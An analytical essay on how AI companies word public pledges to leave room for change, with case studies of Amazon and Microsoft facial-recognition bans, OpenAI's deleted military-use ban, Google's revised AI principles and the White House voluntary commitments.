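# How AI companies word their pledges to allow later change, and which pledges lasted

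## The pledges and the ways their wording allows change

Companies that build large AI models publish rules about what customers may not do with them, and promises about their own conduct, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A pledge here is any public statement by a company that it will or will not do something, whichever document it appears in. Most of these pledges began as voluntary, and the companies have generally kept the power to rewrite them. Companies often signal this in the wording, for example by saying that a rule holds "for now", that a list of bans "may evolve", or that they may lower a safeguard if a competitor releases something dangerous without one. Customers, employees and lawmakers rely on these pledges, so it matters to them how much a pledge is worth when its wording allows change, and whether the kind of wording affects how long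 the pledge lasts.

### Where the pledges appear

A usage policy is a company's set of rules for what customers may do with its models, and the company can change it alone. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products. Anthropic emails customers when it updates the policy, but they can't veto the changes. The *Usage policies* (2026) of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, end with a changelog of fourteen entries going back to February 2021. As written, a ban on weapons work in a usage policy binds only the customer. Outsiders also reasonably read it as a promise that the company won't supply weapons developers, and the company would have to police itself to keep that promise.

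Company principles are short statements of the values and limits a company sets for its own conduct. The company's leadership issues them and can usually revise them without a set procedure. In 2018 Google published seven objectives for its AI work and four kinds of application it would not pursue. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), is a more recent example. Neither text names anyone who must approve an amendment, though Altman promises openness about "when, how, and why" the principles change.

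A safety framework is a company's published document on how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. The company both writes the framework and is bound by it. Twelve developers had published one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them. The earliest, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dates from September 2023 and has been revised many times since. Amending it takes more steps than amending a usage policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

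Frameworks also have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies still write their own frameworks, and the state has very little basis for fining a developer that promised only to "consider" a step.

### Five devices

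The plainest pledge is a flat ban, which has no time limit, condition or exception. Five kinds of wording make a pledge weaker, and many documents contain several of them.

A temporal hedge limits a pledge in time. If a company promises not to sell a product to the police "for one year", the end date is clear. Another kind, the until-clause, ends the pledge when a named event happens, such as the passage of a law. Words like "currently" are looser because they specify neither a date nor an event. Anthropic writes that "for now" its tests for automated research will focus on AI research in particular, so the focus may widen, but Anthropic does not say when.

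A revision clause reserves the company's right to change the pledge itself. In a PDF edition of Google's *AI Principles*, the list of applications the company won't pursue ends with "this list may evolve". The 2018 blog post has the same four items without that sentence, and only a general remark near the top about "willingness to adapt our approach". Anthropic calls the RSP "a living document", and OpenAI heads a paragraph of its usage policies "We update as we learn". Such a clause applies to every promise in the document, including those that look absolute when read alone. A company can revise a voluntary document whether or not it has reserved the right, so the clause mainly warns readers that the pledges may change.

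An exception clause lets a company set a pledge aside in particular cases without removing it. Anthropic may agree on different use restrictions with certain government customers if the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". OpenAI tells users that they may "never" use its services for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, but further down the same page it reserves the power to grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", without listing which ones. A company can also grant permission in a separate document. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), express permissions in a customer's existing agreement continue to apply. Outsiders generally can't read those agreements.

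A competitor clause is an exception clause that lets a company lower its safeguards, or excuses it from raising them, because of what other developers do. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change from one version to the next, cites OpenAI's framework, under which the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A pledge that mentions rivals can instead add a duty. In its Charter, an early statement of principles, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

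Weak verbs are the easiest device to miss. Zhu ranks the verbs in safety frameworks by force, with "must", "will" and "commit to" at the top, then "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and "recommend" at the bottom. A company that only "aims to" do something has kept its word if it tried. One of Zhu's examples is a framework in which safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) "will be updated" through adversarial testing. In the next version, they "may be updated if deemed necessary". A quick reader could take the two for the same promise because the topic hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions, including whether to pause development.

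The last device is the scope limit, which restricts a pledge to some products, models or customers. Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, but it guarantees that it will seek outside review on its own initiative only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company sets a scope limit when it writes the pledge, whereas an exception clause lets it choose the exempt cases later.

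What brings a pledge to an end varies a good deal from one device to another, and so does an outsider's chance of noticing.

| Wording | What ends or loosens the pledge | Who can tell that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A date ("for one year") | The date | Anyone |
| An until-clause | A named event | Anyone, if the event is public |
| "Currently", "for now" | A decision by the company | The company, until it makes an announcement |
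| Revision clause | A decision by the company | Anyone who compares the two versions |
| Exception clause | A decision by the company about one customer or case | Often only the company and that customer |
| Competitor clause | A rival's conduct, as the company judges it | Mainly the company, on partial information |
| Weak verb | Nothing has to end; the company can simply hold back | Hard for anyone to establish |
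| Scope limit | Nothing has to end; the product in question was never covered | Anyone, if the boundary is a clear one |

Classifying a pledge by its grammar can put it in the wrong category. Anthropic promises that if it is far ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is worded as an until-clause, but the duty ends when the company's own belief changes. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure about rivals and will have to use its "best judgment". It is therefore useful to ask who decides whether a pledge's condition has been met.

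Some conditions don't let a company escape its pledge. A pause commitment, for example, is a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place. Anthropic made one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committing not to train or deploy dangerous models "unless" it had implemented adequate protections. The company could meet that condition by doing the safety work, which was the point of the promise.

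### Why a company wants room, and why outsiders worry

There are good reasons for wording pledges loosely. The science of testing AI models is young, and early rules can turn out to be badly set. The first RSP called for a sixfold safety margin between the models Anthropic had tested and the level at which it expected danger. A year later Anthropic dropped the number, explaining that evaluation science wasn't mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It has had similar trouble defining when AI has automated AI research. It rewrote that threshold in February 2026, revised it in April and July, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, a small language model by later standards, and Altman now calls that "a misplaced worry". If the company had turned that worry into a permanent ban, it could not have corrected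 the mistake.

Strict pledges can also distort the measurements they depend on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it would force the company to take very costly steps or stop work. On this view, some flexibility makes reporting more honest.

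A pledge is easy to make, and outsiders worry mostly about what happens later, when keeping it becomes harder because a large customer wants what it forbids or a rival ships first. A clause meant to let the company revise its pledge as it learns also lets it back out under that pressure. The record gives some ground for this worry. Leaving aside newly added commitments, Zhu traced 306 material changes in safety frameworks, meaning edits that alter what a pledge requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. Of these, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere.

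That figure shows the direction of change but gives little evidence of motive, since frameworks that were too strict at first would loosen over time even if every company acted in good faith. One author did the coding with language models and no second human coder, though the direction of the result held when different models recoded a sample. The figure also doesn't show whether companies loosened their pledges when the pledges began to constrain them, which is the concern. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a changelog or stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening.

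### Four outcomes and the first test

A company may keep a pledge, amend it openly, amend it silently, or breach it while it is still in force.

When Anthropic released an earlier model, it promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every later model that was clearly more capable. It kept that pledge in February 2026 by publishing a report for Claude Opus 4.6.

A pledge counts as amended when the company makes a material change and identifies it, whether in a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a published copy of the document with every edit marked). A change is silent when it is material but the company's own account of the revision does not identify it. One revision can contain both kinds of change, so each pledge has to be classified separately. For example, OpenAI disclosed the new competitor clause in the changelog for the second version of its safety framework. But that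 version also has a footnote saying that slimmed-down or fine-tuned copies of less dangerous models ordinarily need no extra safety measures, and Zhu found no mention of it among the changelog's twelve items. Zhu uses "silent" to describe what a reader can find in the record and does not infer any intent to conceal. Some cases are borderline because the changelog gives the topic that changed but not the direction of the change.

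Many edits aren't material. Anthropic says in its *Usage policy update* that its rewording of the surveillance rules "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". A reader has to compare the old and new texts to know whether that is right.

A company breaches a pledge when it breaks a rule that still applies, which is different from amending the rule, even drastically. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the deadline in its own policy. It judged the risk minimal, and in the new version of the policy it lengthened the interval from three months to six. The late evaluation was still a breach because the three-month rule was in force at the time.

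Durability means how long a pledge stays in force without being weakened, and whether it survives its first test, which is the first time it forbids something the company wants to do. Age alone can mislead because some pledges take much longer than others to be tested. Anthropic's evaluation deadline was first tested within about a year, when staff wanted more time to improve their methods. The promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a rival could go untested for many years, because it applies only if a suitable rival comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

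The first test of a pledge is often hard for outsiders to see. A company that turns down a contract because of its usage policy has no duty to say so. A company that decides for itself whether a model has crossed a danger threshold can postpone the test of its pledge by finding that the model has not.

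## Time limits and "until" conditions

The more exactly a pledge states its time limit or "until" condition, the less outsiders depend on the company to learn that the pledge has ended. The best-documented cases, Amazon's and Microsoft's limits on police use of facial recognition, don't clearly show that exact wording also helps a pledge last. Both limits were still in force in mid-2026, about six years after the companies announced them, but neither company now describes its limit with the original time condition.

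### "Currently" and "for some time"

In spring 2023 an open letter called on AI labs to pause development for six months. An early version claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman denied this at an MIT event, which The Decoder (2023) dates to 13 April, saying "We are not, and won't for some time", as quoted by Gizmodo. He was slightly more specific at a Senate hearing on 16 May, testifying that OpenAI was "not currently training what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

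Only "won't for some time" comes close to being a pledge. The rest describes what OpenAI was doing and planning that spring, and a company can change its plans the next day without having lied. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the description either, though The Decoder noted that Altman's denial conflicted with a February analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley. The phrase "what will be GPT-5" made checking even harder, because OpenAI chooses which of its models gets that name. It could have trained a large successor to GPT-4 that summer and called it something else, and the testimony would still have been literally true.

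In mid-November 2023, almost exactly six months after the hearing, Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, but he did not commit to a release date. In May 2024, the company announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which it did not name. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. These events are consistent with what Altman said in 2023, but his statements were so loose that very few sequences of events could have contradicted them. The statements were still useful to OpenAI because they let Altman answer the letter without agreeing to the proposed pause.

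Google's cloud business made a firmer-sounding statement in a December 2018 post about Google's AI work in Asia. As quoted in Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018), Google Cloud had chosen not to offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs (interfaces that let a customer's software call Google's) "before working through important technology and policy questions". The wording resembles an "until" condition, but no outsider can observe when it is met, because it depends on Google finishing its own deliberations. IAPP's *Google's cloud business to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition tech* noted that Kent Walker, the Google executive who wrote the post, did not specify the questions or say whether police and military customers would face a ban.

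This pledge seems to have held for nearly eight years, although its wording alone gave little reason for confidence. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Features list* for its image-analysis service still included the line "Specific individual Facial Recognition is not supported". The service can find a face in a picture and estimate whether the person looks happy or angry, but it does not identify the person.

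Google made one exception within a year. In 2019 it launched a tool that recognises well-known actors and athletes. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud unveils facial ‘Celebrity Recognition’ API that follows AI Principles* compared the launch with the 2018 statement and observed that the new tool was not "general purpose". Google Cloud restricted it to a fixed list of several thousand people, let those people opt out, and stopped customers from adding names even for private use. Google still offers celebrity recognition on request, to media companies and approved partners. The scope limit in the 2018 sentence therefore mattered more than the time limit, because "general-purpose" allowed a narrow product and Google never had to announce that it had finished working through its questions. It is unknown whether Google ever wanted to sell the broader product, so the pledge may not have been tested yet.

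### A fixed term

On 10 June 2020 Amazon announced a "one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", an image-analysis service called Rekognition. The announcement came during nationwide protests over racial injustice and police bias, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, Amazon hoped that the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but the moratorium would have expired on 10 June 2021 whether or not Congress had acted.

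Congress passed no such rules. On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before the ban was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice" and did not elaborate, according to an AFP report in Courthouse News. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that had campaigned on the issue for more than two years, welcomed the extension and urged lawmakers to end police use of the technology altogether (ACLU 2021). The May 2026 service terms for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still include the moratorium with no end date, about six years after Amazon promised it for one year.

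The scope of the promise is less clear. The 2020 post referred to "police use" in general. Under the current terms, the moratorium covers only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations, and it does not apply to searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced the narrower wording through archived copies of the terms. A copy from 24 June 2020 does not mention the moratorium, and the limit to criminal investigations first appears on 26 June, sixteen days after the announcement.

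This looks like a silent change, since the terms narrowed Amazon's earlier promise and the company has not described them as doing so. When Computer Weekly asked in 2024, Amazon replied that it had imposed the moratorium on face comparison in criminal investigations "in June 2020". That description fits the terms but not the post. The post may have been only a summary, and the terms the first full text. Even so, people who had read only the post would have thought that Amazon had ruled out more than it had.

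The difference began to matter in January 2024, when FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition, then in its "initiation" phase. The department described the project as a way of finding items such as weapons, explosives and nudity in images, and did not mention faces. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to facial recognition. Amazon told Computer Weekly that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces, that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation, and that any suggestion it had relaxed the moratorium was "false". When asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as the FBI, Amazon repeated that it applied to "police departments".

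The AWS service terms add to the doubt because, next to the moratorium, they set rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match, and the agency must tell the public that it uses the system. These rules serve no purpose now if the moratorium bars every such agency. Either Amazon is keeping them for when the moratorium ends, or it thinks some law enforcement agencies are not police departments. The terms define "Law Enforcement Agency" but not "police department."

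Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* describes a lawsuit in which a former employee claims that Amazon broke its moratorium by selling Rekognition to police in the United Kingdom. Amazon says it has kept its word. A claim by one party to a lawsuit isn't enough to count the pledge as broken, but it shows how little outsiders can verify about who uses a cloud service.

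### Is a dated pledge the most honest kind?

A pledge with a time limit is arguably less misleading than a permanent one. A company that promises to stop selling a product for one year claims credit for only that year. If it resumes sales the day the year ends, it has kept its pledge and has no reversal to explain. Customers and campaigners can also plan around the date. A company that says "never" and deletes the pledge three years later has misled everyone who believed it, even if it was sincere at the time.

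Amazon's end date also helped by forcing the company to make a decision in the spring of 2021, at a time that reporters and the ACLU knew in advance. Extending the pledge "until further notice" made it longer but much vaguer, and Amazon has since had no set date by which it must say what it intends. One-year renewals would have offered less security on paper but more regular scrutiny, though I doubt many campaigners would have preferred them.

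A weakness of the argument is that a date makes clear only how long a pledge lasts. Amazon stated exactly how long its moratorium would run but was vague about what it covered, which has caused most of the disputes. A short term also lets a company gain goodwill while the public is paying attention and resume sales once it has stopped. Amazon did not do this, but it could have, and the wording of its pledge would then have been no defence against the criticism that the pledge had required little sacrifice.

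Dates work differently when a company promises to do something instead of promising to refrain. If the date passes without action, the company is in breach, so the date binds it where an expiry date would release it. In February 2025 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, published a draft safety framework and said that it planned to release an updated version within three months. That put the deadline in May. xAI missed it, released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July, and published the finished framework on 20 August, about three months late. (Its later revisions are a separate matter.)

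Because xAI had set a time limit, anyone could see that the final version of its safety framework was late, which would not have been possible if it had promised one "soon". However, the company faced no formal penalty, and it released a major model in the meantime. A safety framework is meant to govern decisions like that release, so a three-month delay was more serious than it would be for most corporate documents. A time limit may not do much to deter a company that can tolerate some bad publicity.

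### Waiting for a law

Microsoft made its pledge a day after Amazon and tied it to an event. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights", to govern the technology (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). Smith added that Microsoft wasn't supplying such software to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so the pledge gave up only possible future sales.

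The until-clause has two parts. Anyone can tell whether Congress has passed a national law, but whether that law is "grounded in human rights" is a matter of opinion, and in practice Microsoft would decide. This could tighten the pledge, if Microsoft kept its ban in place after a weak law passed, or loosen it, if Microsoft was eager to sell and decided that a weak law was good enough.

The condition on sales to police departments has not yet been tested. In September 2026, members of Congress were still reviving a bill that would require explicit congressional authorisation for federal biometric systems, as Kimery (2026) reported in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. Even if the bill passed, people could dispute whether a law about federal systems met that condition.

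Microsoft's ban remains in force. Before setting up its face service, customers must agree that it won't be used by or for a US police department. But the condition for ending the ban has changed. According to the June 2026 copy of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the service, the company announced in 2020 that it would not sell to police until "strong regulation, grounded in human rights, has been enacted". Smith's wording, as Vanian quoted him, was different. The word "national" has gone and "regulation" has replaced "law", so a state statute or perhaps an agency's rule might now satisfy the condition. The word "strong" also gives Microsoft more to interpret, and a weak national law that would arguably have met the old condition would fail the new one. The edit could therefore make the ban easier or harder to end, but it clearly makes it harder for an outsider to recognise when the condition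 has been met.

A third version of the pledge has no until-clause. Microsoft's April 2025 code of conduct for its business AI services forbids facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". Read alone, this is an unconditional ban, but Microsoft may update the code "from time to time". The versions of the pledge therefore differ on when the ban ends.

The words "state or local" may have narrowed Microsoft's ban. The September 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API*, one of the documents that the new code replaced, referred only to "a police department in the United States". The new code's version history records that Microsoft merged several codes and removed redundancies, but has no entry about police. If the older phrase covered federal agencies, Microsoft has narrowed the ban without recording the change. If it only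 ever meant city, county and state forces, the new phrase is just a clarification. I think the ordinary meaning of "police department" favours the second reading, though the same uncertainty surrounds Amazon and the FBI. The Microsoft note permits some work for law enforcement, such as identifying a suspect whom officers have already apprehended, if a government authority has specifically authorised it.

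So far, Microsoft's until-clause has had about the same effect as a flat ban. Congress has not legislated, so the ban has continued without any further decision by the company. A pledge of this kind is strongest when the event is rare, public and outside the company's control. An act of Congress is rare and public, but it is only partly outside a company's control, because companies lobby. Amazon, for example, offered to help Congress write the rules.

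The weakness of Microsoft's pledge is that it expires once a law exists, and nobody can know in advance what that law will permit. The law might allow the same police uses that the pledge now prevents, subject to some procedural requirements. The phrase about human rights is the only protection against this, and Microsoft decides what it means. Someone who wants police kept away from the technology altogether would therefore need to judge the pledge by the law likely to replace it.

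### The White House commitments

The most prominent until-clause in AI policy is in the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, agreed to the eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes what the companies promised. They would have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangers. They would also share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. The other commitments include rewards for reporting security flaws and research on society's greatest challenges.

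The companies said they intended to follow these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The word "intended" weakens the pledge, because a company that stops testing its models can say that its intentions have changed.

The event itself is also very hard to identify. No single law is likely to cover eight topics as varied as weight security and climate research, so the pledge might end all at once, one topic at a time, or never. It's unclear whose regulation counts. Wang and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act and Biden's October 2023 executive order as examples of mandatory rules for AI companies. If the order counted, part of the pledge may have lapsed within months of being made. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and the until-clause doesn't provide for reviving a lapsed commitment when the regulation that ended it is withdrawn. California's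 law on safety frameworks also overlaps with some of the commitments. A company could cite any of these as grounds for leaving the pledge, or stay and argue that none of them covers the same issues.

Time words also affected which models the commitments covered. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that marked it. A company behind the leaders could release new models for some time without the commitments applying to any of them. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the best one the company had produced. This brought in companies that were behind, but under this wording the commitments don't apply to a cheaper model that is slightly weaker than the company's best.

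Wang and colleagues write that the commitments "were not undone" when the new administration rescinded the order. That seems formally right, because the order and the commitments were separate instruments. It is less clear whether the companies still consider themselves bound. The White House never set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments, so a company could leave without having to notify any office. The study's compliance scores, which averaged 53%, are based on what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so they cover only the Biden period.

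In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed its reference to the commitments from the transparency section of its website. Anthropic responded that it remained committed to them and would add a section to make this clear. Deleting a web page doesn't end a pledge, and Anthropic's response is some evidence that it hadn't meant to end this one. But because there is no official register, a signatory's own website is one of the few places where the public can see that it still considers itself bound.

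An until-clause is worth much less than Microsoft's if nobody can recognise when its event has happened. A signatory can cite the commitments as evidence of good conduct when a legislator asks about safety, and treat them as superseded when one becomes expensive, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong either time. Better drafting would have helped. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. The text could be as specific about the ending by naming the jurisdiction whose law would trigger it, saying whether each commitment lapses separately, and requiring a company to announce publicly that it considers itself released.

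## Flat bans and open lists in published policies

Readers can't tell from the wording of a flat ban how long it will last. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models with no time limit or exception, and deleted the phrase on 10 January 2024. Google hedged its 2018 promise not to build AI weapons, and deleted it on 4 February 2025. The lack of a hedge did little to protect OpenAI's ban, but the specific wording of both pledges made their deletion easy for outsiders to spot. Meta and Anthropic have instead kept their bans in their published policies and granted exceptions to chosen governments.

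### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Before the change, OpenAI prohibited customers from using its models for "activity that has high risk of physical harm". Its examples included "weapons development" and, separately, "military and warfare". In the new version, OpenAI removed the military item and told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", giving "develop or use weapons" as an example.

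OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept reported it within days in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Its reporters already knew the phrase because the outlet had asked OpenAI the year before whether it would enforce the ban, and OpenAI had been unwilling to say. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of the old and new pages, so readers could check the change themselves.

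OpenAI did not mention the deletion in its changelog. It wrote there that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. In October 2025, that line was still the changelog's only entry for the date of the update.

When reporters asked about the change, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", since ordinary users could now build custom chatbots on its models. He described "Don't harm others" as broad but easy to grasp. That is a fair reason to shorten a long page, but the new text was less clear than the old one on military use. The old policy clearly excluded defence ministries. When The Intercept asked whether the new rule against harm covered all military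 use, Felix declined to say.

Felix gave a more specific reason in a later email. OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work and was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to encourage new tools for securing open-source software. In a statement that Verdict quoted, the company said it "was not clear" whether its old policy, which used the word "military", would have allowed this work.

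The doubt was reasonable because, although DARPA is part of the US defence department, civilian infrastructure and industry depend on this kind of software, and finding its flaws is very different from warfare. OpenAI could have resolved the doubt by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but it removed the whole item, which was far more than the DARPA example required. It also said that one goal of the update was "the ability to have these discussions", so it probably had more than one project in mind. The ban seems to have been tested for the first time around then, and OpenAI rewrote the rule instead of turning down the work.

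Felix said more firmly that the policy still barred anyone, including the military, from using OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI had moved from banning a type of customer to banning certain acts. There is a good case for this change, because a ban on all military use also covers payroll, memos, procurement forms and veterans' medical records, and it's hard to see how banning those uses makes anyone safer. The old ban may not have kept the military out, since The Intercept's review of custom chatbots suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork.

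The hard cases are tasks that are close to violence but do not involve building a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room to support a military's "operational infrastructures". She thought it would be disingenuous to treat command and control systems as separate from the weapons they direct. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on such risks, objected that the new policy emphasised compliance with the law, although much weapons development and warfare is lawful. An intelligence analyst who asks a model to summarise reports about a target's movements is not developing a weapon, but it is debatable whether the analyst is using one.

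In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons and defence technology company, to improve systems that protect US forces from hostile drones. The companies said that the models would help operators make sense of urgent data, and OpenAI presented the work as defensive. OpenAI evidently read its rule against using weapons or destroying property more narrowly than the literal wording, which might seem to cover a system for bringing down drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI said that all uses would have to comply with its usage policies, which by then had no rule that "warfighting" would obviously break.

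By late October 2025 the policies regulated this kind of work. OpenAI listed "national security" among the sensitive areas in which customers may not automate high-stakes decisions "without human review". The rule implies that OpenAI expected some customers to use its models for national security decisions.

### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google's promise came out of a dispute with its own staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google said it would stop work on Maven, and soon afterwards, as Android Authority reported, it published its AI principles. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) described months of debate inside the company before the announcement on 7 June.

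In the principles, Google wrote that "we will not design or deploy AI" in four areas, and called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google therefore promised to stay out of only certain kinds of military work, and each of the four items had a qualifier that left Google some judgement about what was banned.

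| What Google said in 2018 it would not pursue | What was open to interpretation | What became of it in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm" | Google could proceed despite a material risk if it believed the benefits "substantially" outweighed it | A general test of benefits against foreseeable risks remains |
| Weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | What a technology's principal purpose is, and how direct the help must be | Deleted |
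| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Which norms count, and who has accepted them | Deleted |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights | Which principles are widely accepted | A general commitment to align with such principles remains |

The item on overall harm was hardly a ban, since it let Google go ahead whenever it thought the benefits were large enough, which it would presumably do anyway. The surveillance item was stricter, but its limits were unclear because governments disagree about how much they may watch people, and Google did not name a treaty or court whose standard it would follow. The promise ruled out the worst surveillance, but whether it covered other kinds was open to dispute.

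The list might not even have prohibited Project Maven. Software that picks out vehicles and people in drone footage does not injure anyone by itself, and a company could describe the software's principal purpose as sorting images. An opponent would answer that the military uses those images to choose targets, so the software "directly" facilitates injury. Both readings fit the text, even though Google wrote the promise in response to that project.

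The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor. Still, Google cited them as a reason to withdraw only four months after publishing them, which is stronger evidence of an effect than there is for most pledges of this kind.

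Google's 2018 announcement did not include the sentence that later appeared at the end of its list of bans: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." Google had added it to its web page for the principles by April 2024. Someone who had saved only the announcement would have missed the clearest warning that the bans themselves might change.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and the list with a shorter text under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It now promises human oversight and "due diligence" to align its work with international law and human rights, among other aims. This is a commitment to a process, so a company can carry out due diligence on a weapons project and still build the weapon. The old text ruled that out if the weapon's principal purpose was to cause injury.

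Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, gave the reasons in a blog post the same day. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention the promises about weapons and surveillance.

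Their argument about democracies is a reason to do more defence work, and some people who accept it would say that Google's old refusal left that work to less careful companies. But it is a poor reason to delete the item on surveillance, which ruled out only surveillance that violated accepted norms. A company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights should have had little trouble keeping that item. Google may have thought that the general commitment to human rights covered such surveillance, but if so, it replaced a specific promise with a vague one and did not say why.

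Google's reasons for the 2025 change also fit badly with its revision clause. Google had said that the list might evolve as its "experience in this space deepens", which suggests that changes would follow from learning more about the four kinds of application. In 2025, it mainly cited the spread of AI and international competition. A revision clause that names one reason for change can lead readers to expect that reason, but Google's clause did not rule out others.

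Google left the 2018 announcement online and added a note at the top that reads "We've made updates to our AI Principles." Google didn't identify what it had removed in either the note or the blog post, but reporters noticed the missing list the same day. Anyone could still find the old text and compare it with the new one, which OpenAI didn't offer when it changed its usage policy.

### What specific words make visible

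A usage policy sets out only what the company disallows today, though readers may take a flat ban in one to be permanent. OpenAI's history of rewriting its policy page was a better guide to how long a rule might last than the firmness of the phrase "military and warfare". Google at least warned readers that its list might change, though it didn't say when or which item it would drop first.

People can search for specific words, which makes changes to a policy easier to detect. After OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its policy page, a reporter needed only an old copy to prove the change. A company can weaken a vague rule without editing it. If OpenAI had only ever told users not to harm others, it could have started working with the Pentagon by deciding that the work was not harmful, and no change in the text would have alerted anyone.

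In December 2024, OpenAI partnered with Anduril to help defend troops from drones. Under its old policy, OpenAI would have had to delete "military and warfare", make an exception or openly ignore the rule. By the time of the deal, it had a rule about harm and weapons, which it did not have to change. The January 2024 rewrite therefore removed one restriction and also made later shifts in the company's position harder to trace through its policies.

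Google dropped the two items on its list that covered recognisable products, namely weapons and surveillance tools. It kept some form of the general language about harm and human rights, possibly because vague promises rarely get in the way of a particular contract and a company has little reason to remove them. Their survival in the text is weak evidence that Google follows them.

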